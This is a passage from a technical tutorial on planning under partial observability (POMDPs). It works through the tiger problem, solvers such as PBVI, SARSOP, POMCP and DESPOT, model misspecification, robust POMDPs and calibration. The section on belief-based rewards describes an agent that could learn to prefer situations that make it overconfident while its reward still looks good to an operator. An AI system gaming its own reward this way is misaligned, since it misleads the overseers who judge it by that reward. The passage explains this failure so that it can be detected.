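| 0.90 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +4.9 |
| 0.970 | +6.7 | −1 | +5.7 | +6.6 |
| 0.99 | +8.9 | −1 | +7.9 | +7.9 |

With two steps left, listening first is never worse than opening a door first. Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door, so an agent that opens first has a belief of 0.50 at its last step. Its best action then is to listen, which has a reward of −1 and gives it information it has no steps left to use. An agent that listens first gets the same −1 but can use what it hears to choose a door. When the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is above about 0.98, the two orders have the same expected reward, because the agent would open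 the right-hand door whichever sound it heard.

Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy also begins by listening when three steps remain, but that with four or more steps left, an agent with certain beliefs should open a door at once. When there is no fixed end and future rewards are discounted, an agent that starts at a belief of 0.50 should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Its belief that the tiger is on that side is then 0.970, and it should open the other door.

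Waiting for a lead of three would raise the belief to 0.995, but it would take 4.2 sounds on average instead of 2.7. The average reward per door, after subtracting the penalty for listening, would rise from 4.0 to about 5.2, but the agent would open fewer doors in the same number of steps. Over a long run without discounting, its average reward per step would be 0.98 with a lead of three and 1.08 with a lead of two.

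How confident an agent should be before acting also depends on the quality of its evidence. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the best policy required a lead of five, or a belief of 0.957. At a lead of four, the belief is 0.922, which is above the one-step threshold of 0.90, but the agent keeps listening. An operator who applied a fixed rule such as "let it act at 90%" would therefore sometimes intervene at the wrong time, even if the belief were correct.

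### Policy trees and alpha-vectors

A planner that looks several steps ahead has to choose a *policy tree* instead of a single action. The root holds the first action, and each possible observation has a branch leading to the next action, down to the last step. In the tiger example, one policy tree is "listen; if the sound comes from the left, open the right-hand door, and otherwise listen again".

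The planner can calculate what a tree is worth in each state without knowing the belief. If the tiger is on the left, the example tree pays 1 to listen. It then earns 10 with probability 0.85 and loses another 1 with probability 0.15, for a total of +7.35. If the tiger is on the right, the total is −1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85. The pair (7.35, −16.85) is the tree's *alpha-vector*. For a general tree, each entry is

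α(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Σₒ O(s′, a, o) αₒ(s′),

where a is the action at the root and αₒ is the vector of the subtree that follows observation o.

The value of the tree from belief b is the average of its entries, Σₛ b(s) α(s). At p = 0.970, the example tree is worth 0.970 × 7.35 − 0.030 × 16.85, or about 6.6, which matches the table. The best value that the agent can get from b is the highest of these averages over all trees:

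Vₜ(b) = max over α of Σₛ b(s) α(s).

In the tiger problem, the value of each tree is a straight line when plotted against p. The agent can choose whichever tree is best at its current belief, so Vₜ follows the highest line at every point. This makes Vₜ *piecewise linear and convex*, meaning that it is a chain of straight segments that can only bend upwards. With three states, the lines become planes and the surface looks like a bowl, and the same pattern continues in higher dimensions. A finite list of vectors therefore gives the exact value of every belief, even though there are infinitely many beliefs.

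With one step left, the tiger problem has three vectors, one for each action. With two steps left, there are 27 possible trees, since each has one of three actions at the root and one of three after each of the two sounds. Only five of these trees are the best choice for some range of beliefs, so the planner can discard the rest. It builds the three-step trees from those five and repeats the process for each additional step.

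The planner must discard vectors because the number of candidates grows very fast. If it has kept m vectors, the next step produces |A| × m^|Ω| candidates, where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of observations. With three actions and five vectors, there are 75 candidates for two observations and about 92 billion for 15. Kaelbling and colleagues developed the witness algorithm, which looks for beliefs at which the current vectors give too low a value and adds only the vectors needed there, but they reported that it became impractical for problems with more than about 15 states and 15 observations.

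### What an observation is worth

The upward bend in the value function explains why information is useful. Near the ends of the curve, the agent is almost sure where the tiger is and can choose an action that suits the true state. In the middle it has to settle for a cautious action. An observation moves the belief away from its present point, sometimes to one side and sometimes to the other. On a curve that bends upwards, the average of the values at the new points is at least as high as the value at the old one. For an observation that leaves the state unchanged, its value is

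Σₒ Pr(o) V(bₒ) − V(b),

where bₒ is the belief after observation o. This is never negative, and an agent should pay for the observation only if its value exceeds its cost.

Suppose the tiger agent can hear one more sound before its final action. At p = 0.85, the sound is worth 5.7. If it comes from the left, the belief rises to 0.970 and the agent can open the right-hand door; if it comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.50 and the agent listens. At 0.970, the sound is worth 0.9, slightly less than the penalty of 1 for listening. At 0.99, it is worth nothing, because neither sound would change the agent's choice of door.

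A single sound also has no value at 0.50, where the agent is most uncertain, because it would take the belief only to 0.85 or 0.15, and the agent would not open a door at either. Two sounds can take the belief to 0.970, so the benefit appears only when the planner considers both together. A planner that valued each observation only by its effect on the next decision would assign no benefit to starting to listen. The degree of uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent should gather information, which depends on whether a series of observations could change its action without too large a penalty.

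### How hard the problem is in general

Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2008) summarise the two main complexity results in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that solving a POMDP exactly over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. No known algorithm solves these problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in a 1999 paper that the problem is undecidable with an infinite number of steps, so no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a policy exists that earns more than a given amount.

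Even approximating the best policy can be intractable, and switching to another formalism doesn't help. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, notes that planning a path for a single point in three dimensions, with uncertain control and position, is PSPACE-hard even when it isn't formulated as a POMDP.

But these results describe the worst case over all possible problems, so a planner may still find good policies for many particular ones. The undecidability result matters less when rewards are discounted, because a planner can then ignore the distant future and bound the resulting error. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 90 steps carries about 1% of the total weight. PSPACE-completeness is a more practical obstacle. Planners avoid it when the agent starts from a known belief and can reach only a small part of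 the space of possible beliefs, or when a simple policy is nearly as good as the best one.

### Planning before the agent acts

An *offline* planner computes the whole policy in advance. At run time, the agent only has to update its belief and look up the best alpha-vector. Point-based planners make the advance computation manageable by finding good vectors for a sample of beliefs rather than for every belief. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts at 0.50 and listens can only hold the beliefs 0.50, 0.85, 0.970, 0.995 and so on, or their mirror images. A planner that finds good vectors for the first few of these can skip beliefs such as 0.73, which the agent never reaches.

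Point-based value iteration (PBVI), which Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced in 2003, works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains only the agent's initial belief.
2. For each belief in the set, compute the vector that is best at that belief. To do this, try every action, use the existing vectors to find the best continuation after each observation, and keep the action with the highest total.
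3. For each belief in the set, simulate one step of every action. Add the resulting belief that lies farthest from those already in the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until time runs out.

Point-based value iteration (PBVI) keeps at most one vector per sampled belief, so the list of vectors never grows larger than the set of beliefs. With five actions, 30 observations and 100 vectors, an exact step would generate 5 × 100³⁰ candidates. Ross and colleagues explain that the values PBVI computes are lower bounds on what the agent could achieve, and that a designer can make them more precise by sampling more beliefs.

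The standard test at the time was Tag, in which a robot chases a fleeing target through a grid of 29 cells. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when both are in the same cell. This gives 870 states, whereas most earlier test problems had fewer than 30. According to Kurniawati, who helped develop SARSOP, PBVI found a good policy for Tag in about 50 hours, HSVI2 later found a better one in 2 hours, and SARSOP found an even better one in 6 seconds. Computers became faster over those five years, but that can account for only a small part of the 30,000-fold reduction in time.

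Most of the improvement came from choosing the sampled beliefs more carefully. HSVI2 keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief and explores where the gap between them is large. It computes its first upper bound by assuming that the agent can see the state. SARSOP uses similar bounds but tries to sample only the beliefs that the agent would reach under the best policy, which are usually far fewer than those it could reach by acting arbitrarily. The best policy is unknown at the start, so SARSOP predicts which beliefs are worth exploring and revises those predictions as it runs. If the upper bound for one action falls below the lower bound for another, SARSOP discards the worse action and everything that would follow from it. Kurniawati reports that SARSOP found good policies for a problem with over 100,000 states.

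An offline policy's vectors give an action for every belief, but the planner has optimised those actions only near the beliefs it sampled, which are those it expected the agent to reach. If an operator overrides the robot's belief and places it on the second floor, which the planner never considered, the robot will still act, but perhaps badly. Ross and colleagues also point out that even a small change in how the environment behaves can require recomputing the whole policy, which can take hours or days.

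### Planning while the agent acts

An *online* planner chooses one action at a time. It searches forward from the current belief, carries out the best action it has found, updates the belief and searches again. A change in the task or the model can affect the next decision, so this approach suits a system whose operator may revise its instructions. The drawback is that the planner may have only a second or less for each choice.

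The planner searches a tree that alternates between actions and observations. A complete tree of depth D has on the order of |A|ᴰ|Ω|ᴰ nodes. Tag has five actions and 30 observations, so three steps give about 3.4 million branches and ten steps give more than 10²¹. Practical methods therefore examine only a sample of the tree.

POMCP, which Silver and Veness presented in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, samples the tree by playing out many imagined futures. The belief is a set of particles, and the planner repeats these steps until its time is up:

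1. Draw one particle from the current belief and treat it as the true state.
2. Choose an action by balancing its average result so far against how rarely the planner has tried it. The rule picks the action a with the highest V(ha) + c√(ln N(h) / N(ha)), where h is the imagined history, V(ha) is the average result of a after h, N(h) and N(ha) count the visits, and c sets how strongly the planner favours actions it has rarely tried.
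3. Pass the state and action to a simulator, which returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Follow the branch for that observation and store the new state there as a particle.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation reaches a branch that is not yet in the tree. Add it, and estimate its value by letting a simple default policy play on from there.
5. Use the total reward to update the averages of all the actions along the path.

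The planner then carries out the action with the best average, and a particle filter uses the real observation to update the belief. Each simulation treats one state as true, but the planner does not use that knowledge to choose actions. It keeps its averages by history, and many particles with different states pass through the same history, so an action gets a high average only if it works across the states that the agent could not tell apart.

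POMCP needs only a simulator that can generate outcomes, so the designer doesn't have to write down the transition and observation probabilities. Silver and Veness tested it on a version of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶.

### Where sampling misleads the planner

POMCP can be slow to discover a plan that looks bad at first. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a small problem. A person starts at one end of a dark bridge with ten positions and is slightly unsure of the exact spot. Each move loses 1 point until the person reaches the far side, and calling for rescue loses 20 points plus 1 for every position already covered. The best plan is to keep walking, but POMCP chose rescue near the start and scored −20, when the best possible score was −7.4. Its default policy was to call for rescue at once,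 so in most simulations a step forward increased the penalty for rescue. The benefit of walking appears only in simulations where the person walks all the way across.

The same paper introduces an alternative planner, DESPOT, which fixes the randomness in advance. It draws K *scenarios*, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine the outcome of every later action. The planner looks for one policy that does well on average over all K scenarios. The tree branches only on observations that occur in some scenario, so it has on the order of |A|ᴰK nodes instead of |A|ᴰ|Ω|ᴰ. To save more time, the planner keeps upper and lower bounds on each node's value and explores the parts of the tree where those bounds are far apart.

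Ye and colleagues proved that the number of scenarios required grows with the size of a good policy and only logarithmically with the number of actions and observations. If a small policy is nearly optimal, a few hundred scenarios can be enough, even in an enormous state space. They compared several planners, giving each online method one second per step. In the results, higher scores are better, and a dash means the method ran out of memory.

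| Problem | States | Observations | SARSOP (offline) | POMCP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge crossing | 10 | 1 | −7.4 | −20.0 | −7.4 |
| Tag | 870 | 30 | −6.0 | −7.1 | −6.2 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | about 1.5 million | – | −19.6 | −8.5 |
| Rock Sample, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 3 | 21.5 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| Rock Sample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 3 | 21.6 | 18.1 | 21.8 |
| Rock Sample, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 3 | – | 12.2 | 18.6 |
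| Partially observable Pac-Man | about 10⁵⁶ | 1,024 | – | 294 | 318 |

In Rock Sample, a rover decides which rocks are worth collecting, using a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. In Laser Tag, a robot must work out its own position from noisy distance readings while it chases its target.

The table shows that offline planning is hard to beat on problems small enough for it, but it is weaker evidence that DESPOT is better than POMCP. Ye and colleagues ran POMCP themselves, and its scores on Rock Sample were lower than the 20.7, 20.0 and 15.3 that Silver and Veness had published for the three sizes. With the published scores, the two methods are about equal on the smallest version and DESPOT is still ahead on the largest. On Laser Tag, POMCP also had a cruder default policy, so not all of the difference is due to the search. DESPOT has also worked outside simulation. Its developers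 used it to steer a golf cart among pedestrians in real time, and it was part of a mine-detection system that won a robotics competition in 2015.

DESPOT can overfit to its scenarios. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with an adventurer who can drive towards a treasure worth between 101 and 150, but whose vehicle has a 50% chance of serious damage on every move. The best choice is to stay put. When the treasure had two possible values, DESPOT with 500 scenarios always chose correctly. With 50 possible values, about half of the computed plans were to drive towards the treasure. Each value gave a different sensor reading, so the 500 scenarios were divided among 50 readings, and in some of these small groups the vehicle happened to survive more often than expected from the 50% risk. DESPOT restored the correct choice with *regularisation*, a penalty on large policies that stops the planner from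 building elaborate plans on a few samples.

An operator would have found nothing wrong with the adventurer's belief. The error arose later, during the search, when the planner estimated a risk from a handful of samples. If a display shows an action's expected result next to the belief, that figure can be too optimistic even when the belief is accurate.

### Continuous observations

Cameras and range finders spread the samples even more thinly because they almost never give exactly the same reading twice. In POMCP, every simulation then creates a new branch that holds a single particle. A belief with one particle represents complete certainty, so the planner acts as if it will know the true state after its next step. It therefore places no value on gathering information. QMDP, a shortcut covered in a later section, makes the same assumption by design.

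If a designer rounds the readings into bins, bins that are too fine leave the tree too large, and bins that are too coarse prevent the planner from distinguishing readings that call for different actions. POMCPOW, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer published in 2018, avoids fixed bins by limiting how quickly new branches can appear, a technique known as progressive widening. If the limit is the square root of the number of visits, 10,000 simulations share 100 branches. Once the limit is reached, a simulation has to follow an existing branch, and the planner weights the simulation's particle by how well it fits that branch's reading. Calculating this weight requires a formula for the probability of each reading, which POMCP does not need.

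AdaOPS (2021) instead gives each node of the tree a full set of particles from the start. It adjusts the number of particles to the belief and merges branches whose beliefs are similar. Benchetrit and colleagues contrast this approach with POMCPOW, which adds particles to a node whenever it returns there, so its beliefs are most detailed in the promising parts of the tree. Methods such as AdaOPS start with a better belief at every node, but they use as much computation on unpromising nodes as on promising ones, and their beliefs do not improve with more time. If time is short, they may not search far ahead.

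### Looking far ahead

The number of possible futures multiplies with every step, so planning is difficult when the benefit of an action comes late. Suppose the nearest sign is 40 moves away from the lost office robot. A planner that looks 15 steps ahead will account for the extra moves in the detour but not for the benefit of reaching the sign. Kurniawati notes that robots often need to look ahead 30 steps or more. In 2026, *Think Fast and Far*, by Liang, Kim and colleagues, still described horizons of 15 steps or more as difficult and said that existing online planners tend to do poorly beyond that point.

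The usual remedy is to plan with *macro-actions*, which are sequences of actions such as "drive to the end of the corridor". With five actions, there are about 9 × 10²⁰ possible sequences of 30 moves. If the planner chooses among five macro-actions of ten moves each, it only has to compare 125. But a plan made of fixed sequences can't respond to anything the robot sees partway through one. Kurniawati describes a method that limits this problem by building macro-actions only from stretches in which observations have little value. In an empty corridor, for example, nothing the robot could see would change where it goes next.

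Liang and colleagues generate macro-actions during operation with a fast motion planner, a program that finds collision-free routes on the assumption that every movement will work exactly. It needs only microseconds per route, so it can suggest many candidates before each decision. Their method, ROP-RAS3, also changes the objective. It starts from a *reference policy* π̄ that picks among the suggested routes at random, and it charges a penalty for departing from that policy. The best solution to this modified problem has an explicit form:

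π\*(a | b) ∝ π̄(a | b) exp(η Q(b, a)).

The agent is more likely to choose an action if the reference policy gives it a high probability or its value Q is high, and the parameter η sets how much the value counts. The planner can estimate this by sampling some of the actions, whereas POMCP and DESPOT must try every action at every node they expand.

Liang and colleagues tested their method on seven navigation and manipulation tasks, with up to 3,000 look-ahead steps and states described by up to 35 numbers. It succeeded more often than the other planners on every task, sometimes several times as often. They also ran it on a physical robot. These are the developers' own results. The method solves a modified problem, so a high success rate does not show that its policies are close to optimal for the original one. The method also depends on a motion planner to suggest good routes. The results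 are encouraging for robots that must navigate a physical space, but they provide little evidence about problems with no map to search, such as diagnosing a fault.

### Rewards for being certain

In a standard POMDP, information is useful only because it helps the agent earn other rewards. But sometimes reducing uncertainty is the task itself, as when an operator sends a robot to survey a building or work out its own location. A ρ-POMDP handles this by letting the reward ρ(b, a) be any function of the belief. Designers often reward the agent for lowering the entropy of its belief. In the tiger problem, the entropy is 1 bit at a belief of 0.50, 0.61 bits at 0.85 and 0.20 bits at 0.970. An agent with this reward would have reason to listen even if it never had to open a door.

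Because such a reward is not a weighted average of state rewards, the alpha-vector method no longer applies directly. Earlier planners for ρ-POMDPs worked only if the reward function had a certain mathematical shape. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) removes this restriction by building on POMCP, and gives two examples that the earlier methods could not handle. In one, the agent tries to keep an adversary as uncertain as possible. In the other, the agent gathers information about some facts while learning as little as possible about confidential ones, a problem that could arise in medicine or home automation.

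The planner needs a new entropy value every time it adds a particle to a node, so the computation soon adds up. Benchetrit and colleagues extend POMCPOW to this kind of problem by updating the previous entropy value for each new particle instead of recalculating it from scratch. They report that this reduces computation by orders of magnitude. They also prove a lower bound on how often their search revisits each node, so the beliefs used to calculate rewards become more accurate as planning continues.

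A reward based on the belief measures real success only if the model is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent in an ordinary belief MDP may appear to earn rewards merely for *believing* that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from correct transition and observation models, so its probabilities are the true ones and the expected reward is the true expected reward. But suppose the tiger agent assumes that its hearing is 85% accurate when it is really 65% accurate. After two sounds from the left, it calculates a 0.970 probability that the tiger is on the left and expects to earn 6.7 by opening the right-hand door. The true probability is 0.775, and the true expected reward is −14.7.

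In the standard problem, this mistake eventually becomes visible because the agent keeps meeting the tiger and its rewards fall short of its predictions. An agent rewarded for low entropy gets no such correction, because it computes the reward from its own belief. It receives full credit for being 97% sure even though it is wrong almost a quarter of the time, and it could learn to prefer situations that make it overconfident. The resting caver's particle filter collapses to a single location without any new evidence, and that collapse would raise an entropy-based reward. An operator who checked only the reward would conclude that the system was doing well. To find the error, the operator would have to compare the system's beliefs with the true state.

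## When the model behind the belief is wrong

The Bayes filter does the same arithmetic whether or not its models match the world, and the probabilities it produces always add up to 1. The belief alone therefore doesn't reveal an error in the model.

The tiger agent from the previous section shows how much reward an agent can lose when its model is wrong. It assumes its hearing is 85% accurate, but the true figure is 65%. After two matching sounds its belief is 0.970, while the correct value is 0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) = 0.775, and opening the door loses 14.7 on average. The agent repeats this mistake at every pair of doors. In the long run it averages −3.9 per step, instead of the +1.1 its model predicts. An agent that only listened would lose just 1 per step.

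Much smaller errors also do harm. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for calculating how far an observation model can be off before a given policy loses more than a chosen share of its value. The worst-case value can only fall as the permitted deviation grows, so the algorithm can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. In the tiger problem, a deviation of 0.0031 in the observation probabilities can reduce the policy's value by 5%, and a deviation of 0.0469 can reduce it by 85%. A policy that assumes hearing is right 85% of the time would therefore lose most of its value if hearing were right only 80% of the time.

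Other problems are less sensitive to model error. In a small version of Rock Sample, the rover's policy loses 5% only when the deviation reaches 0.14, and it never loses more than 35% at any deviation. Kraske and colleagues also compare two policies for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and one for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each policy passes roughly one faulty part in 100 on the machine it was designed for, but the second tolerates a much larger drop in accuracy, so a designer who expects the sensors to age has reason to prefer it.

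### Double-counted evidence and missing states

Suppose the tiger agent's hearing really is 85% accurate, but it has two microphones and treats them as independent. If both pick up the same echo, they are always right or wrong together, and the second adds no information. When both point left, the agent believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.970. The correct probability is 0.85, and opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 on average. If the second microphone copies the first half the time and is otherwise independent, the correct probability is 0.90 and the average loss is 0.9. Extra microphones make the overconfidence worse. With ten that share every error, the agent would calculate odds of 34 million to one, when the true odds are still less than six to one.

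A different failure occurs if there is a tiger behind each door, a state missing from the agent's model. Sounds then come from both sides equally often, and it takes four sounds on average for one side to get two ahead. The agent then assigns a probability of 0.970 to the other door being safe, opens it and loses 100 every time. The correction step divides all the probability among the listed states, however badly they fit the observations. A designer can add a catch-all state for "something else", but the filter can use it only if the designer also specifies what the agent would observe in that state.

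Errors in a belief can stay bounded even when the models are wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a filter in which each update adds a new error from the wrong models and carries over a fraction α of the old one. If α is below 1, the accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error from one step, which is a factor of 2 for α = 0.5 and 20 for α = 0.95. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) gives a similar bound on the performance a controller loses by running the wrong filter, in terms of the model error and the error in the starting belief. These results are reassuring for a moving robot, whose old position soon stops mattering. They help less with facts that never change, such as which of two maps is right, because the transition model then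 does nothing to reduce an old error and only the observations can correct it.

### Adding the unknown parameters to the state

If the true model is one of a short list, the planner can treat the model's identity as part of the hidden state, as the first section explained. The table compares a tiger agent that does this with two agents that are certain of their accuracy. The first agent starts with equal probabilities for 85% and 65% accuracy.

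| Sounds heard | Belief in "left" if certain of 85% | Belief in "left" if certain of 65% | Belief in "left" if unsure | Unsure agent's probability that accuracy is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| Left, left | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.888 | 0.58 |
| Left, right, left, left | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.860 | 0.43 |
| Left, left, left | 0.995 | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.66 |

Only the unsure agent is less confident after "left, right, left, left" than after "left, left". With one action remaining, it would listen again after two matching sounds, because opening the door would lose 2.4 on average. After three matching sounds, it would open the door.

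A Bayes-adaptive POMDP applies the same idea when the parameters can take any value. *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) introduced it so that an agent could learn its model and track the state at the same time. The agent counts how often each transition and observation has occurred, and these counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over unknown probabilities. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the enlarged hidden state, or hyper-state, as the ordinary state together with the transition and observation counts.

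An agent in the tiger problem might start with counts of 17 correct sounds and 3 wrong ones, which give an estimated accuracy of 0.85. When it hears the tiger on the left, it should add 1 to the correct count if the tiger is on the left and 1 to the wrong count if the tiger is on the right. It doesn't know where the tiger is, so its belief has to include both possibilities, each with its own counts. A planner that searches over these beliefs can value an action for what it reveals about the model. For example, the agent might listen a few extra times early on to find out how good its hearing is.

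The main drawback is size. A full set of counts for Tag, which has 870 states, five actions and 30 observations, would have about 3.8 million entries for transitions and 130,000 for observations. The counts can also grow without limit, and *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the enlarged state space is therefore finite only if the number of steps is finite. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) deals with the size by sampling. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) states that earlier methods could handle only a handful of unknown parameters. It uses the structure of the problem to reduce the number of parameters, so that the agent can generalise between similar states.

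The method also depends heavily on the starting distribution. An agent that considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely can never locate the tiger by listening. Hearing with 85% accuracy when the tiger is on the left produces each sound with the same probability as hearing with 15% accuracy when the tiger is on the right, so the belief stays at 0.50 after any number of sounds. The agent can learn where the tiger is only if the designer rules out hearing worse than chance, or if it can check what was behind a door.

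The counts also cannot make up for a state missing from the model. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) adds an explicit belief to a language-model agent. It accepts a Bayes-adaptive model when the parameters are uncertain, but warns that if the model is outright misspecified, "none of the guarantees survive". The same applies to classical planners and to models written by a language model, which a later section covers.

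### Planning for the worst model

A robust POMDP doesn't require a probability for each candidate model. The designer specifies an *uncertainty set*, such as every observation model in which listening is between 65% and 85% accurate, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst model in the set:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P).

Here π is a policy, 𝒫 is the uncertainty set and V(π, P) is the expected reward of π under model P. A common way to build the set, described in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), is to estimate the transition probabilities from data and include every model within a distance ε of the estimate. *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization* (Suilen, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) uses probability intervals, which suit a sensor whose accuracy the designer knows only roughly.

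If the agent can see the state, and the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest, planning changes very little. Suilen, in a seminar for the imprecise-probability society SIPTA, gives the modified Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) V(s′) ].

This kind of independence is called *rectangularity*. Osogami (2015) proved in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* that the worst-case value is still a convex function of the belief when states are hidden, and used this result to adapt value iteration and point-based value iteration.

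The benefit, as *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) notes, is that the robust value is a lower bound on the true value. This guarantee holds only if the true model is in the set, and the agent gives up some reward whenever the true model is better than the worst one. The next table gives the undiscounted long-run average reward per step for tiger agents that open a door once one side has a given lead.

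| Lead required | True accuracy 85% | True accuracy 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | −3.94 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −1.46 |
| 4 | 0.63 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| 6 | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Never open a door | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A worst-case planner choosing among these rules would require a lead of six, because it ranks them only by the right-hand column. If hearing were good, the agent would then earn 0.15 per step instead of 1.08. A lead of three gives up only 0.10 when hearing is good and avoids most of the loss when it is bad. A designer who thought good hearing nine times as likely as bad would choose a lead of three, but a worst-case planner cannot use that information. If the designer widened the range of accuracies to include 50%, the agent would never open a door.

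Worst-case planning can be even more cautious if the worst model is allowed to change. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, treat the problem as a game in which "nature" picks the model to hurt the agent. In their delivery drone example, a dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so nature should have to choose once, while wind varies, so nature may choose again at every step. For rectangular problems with a visible state, both assumptions lead to the same value. Bovy and colleagues show that the values can differ when the state is hidden. In one example, the value is 66.7 if nature's choice is fixed and 65.5 if it can change. Whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing can matter much more. In another example, the agent can guarantee 30 if nature sees the action first and 150 if it doesn't.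 An operator shown a "guaranteed" value would need to know which assumptions it depends on.

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that allowing the environment to change completely at each step can be overly conservative. It assumes instead that the environment follows one model from a finite list, fixed at the start. In the paper's small example, an agent must reach an exit without hitting an obstacle that may be in any of three places. A policy designed for one of these places averages at least one collision in at least one of the other two. The paper's method repeatedly finds the model on which the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to perform better on it. In the example, this produces a controller with only two memory nodes that infers the obstacle's location from its observations and has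 at most about a 2% chance of hitting it. The paper reports that the method scales to more than 100,000 models, although it does not guarantee the best policy.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same assumption to experts who disagree, for example about how to protect an endangered bird. It adds the identity of the correct model to the hidden state, as a Bayesian agent would, and then assumes the starting probabilities that give the agent the lowest value. Because the value function is convex, a linear program can find them. The robust agent therefore plans much like a Bayesian agent with that starting belief, except that it may have to choose among several policies at random. On versions of Rock Sample, this took between 2 and 65 times as long as solving the separate models, and the running time rose steeply with the number of models. The robust policy's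 guaranteed reward was far above the worst result of acting on the wrong expert's model.

In general, robust POMDPs are at least as hard to solve as ordinary ones. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust POMDPs with rectangular uncertainty are equivalent to games between two players with limited information. It also shows that no algorithm can always decide whether an agent can guarantee more than a given expected discounted reward, although an algorithm can approximate the best guaranteed value to any precision. The results also cover risk measures such as *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over the worst outcomes. For a tiger agent whose belief of 0.970 is correct, opening the door has an expected reward of +6.7, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is about −56. A designer can combine a risk measure, which protects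 against bad luck under a given model, with an uncertainty set, which protects against having the wrong model.

### Keeping a set of beliefs

An agent can also represent its doubt about the model in the belief itself. An *imprecise* or *credal* belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent updates it by applying the Bayes filter to every member. If the tiger agent knows only that its accuracy is a fixed number between 65% and 85%, then after two sounds from the left, its probability that the tiger is on the left ranges from 0.775 to 0.970. With one action remaining, opening the right-hand door is worth between −14.7 and +6.7, listening is worth −1, and opening the left-hand door is worth between −96.7 and −75.3.

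The agent then needs a rule for choosing between ranges. There are several:

- *Maximin* picks the action with the best worst-case value, so the agent listens.
- *Interval dominance* discards an action if its highest value is below another action's lowest value.
- *Maximality* discards an action if some other action is better under every belief in the set.
- *E-admissibility* keeps an action if it is the best choice under at least one belief in the set.

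The last three rules all discard opening the left-hand door here, but keep both listening and opening the right-hand door. The main objection to using these rules in a machine that has to act is that they leave the decision unsettled. With an operator present, the same result can be useful because it shows that the choice depends on something the designer doesn't know, which a single belief of 0.888 would hide.

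Evidence can also widen the range of an agent's probabilities. Suppose the accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 85%, and the agent starts with a probability of exactly 0.50 for each door. One sound from the left turns the probability of "left" into a range of 0.40 to 0.85, and one from the right turns it into a range of 0.15 to 0.60. The agent's belief becomes less precise whichever sound it hears, an effect called *dilation*. An agent that starts with every probability between 0 and 1 never narrows the range, however many sounds it hears. The designer therefore has to exclude some possibilities in advance, which requires a judgement much like choosing a starting distribution. The agent also needs extra computation to track the extremes of the set, which can multiply with each step if the model may change.

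### Comparing beliefs with the truth

If someone eventually learns the true state, the simplest check is a *calibration curve*. An engineer groups the system's past beliefs by stated probability and plots that probability against how often the beliefs in each group were true. For a well-calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal. The tiger agent that overrates its hearing would have a point at a stated probability of 0.970 and an observed frequency of 0.775.

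The error takes time to show up. In 20 openings at a belief of 0.970, the agent should meet the tiger about 0.6 times, but if its hearing is only 65% accurate, it will meet the tiger about 4.5 times. An alarm set to go off at three or more meetings would falsely flag a sound agent about 2% of the time and catch the faulty one about 86% of the time, but by then the agent has taken a penalty of 100 for each meeting. Calibration can also look good when the belief is of little use, as with an agent that always reports 0.50. An office robot that is overconfident on one floor and underconfident on another may look well calibrated when an engineer pools the data from both floors.

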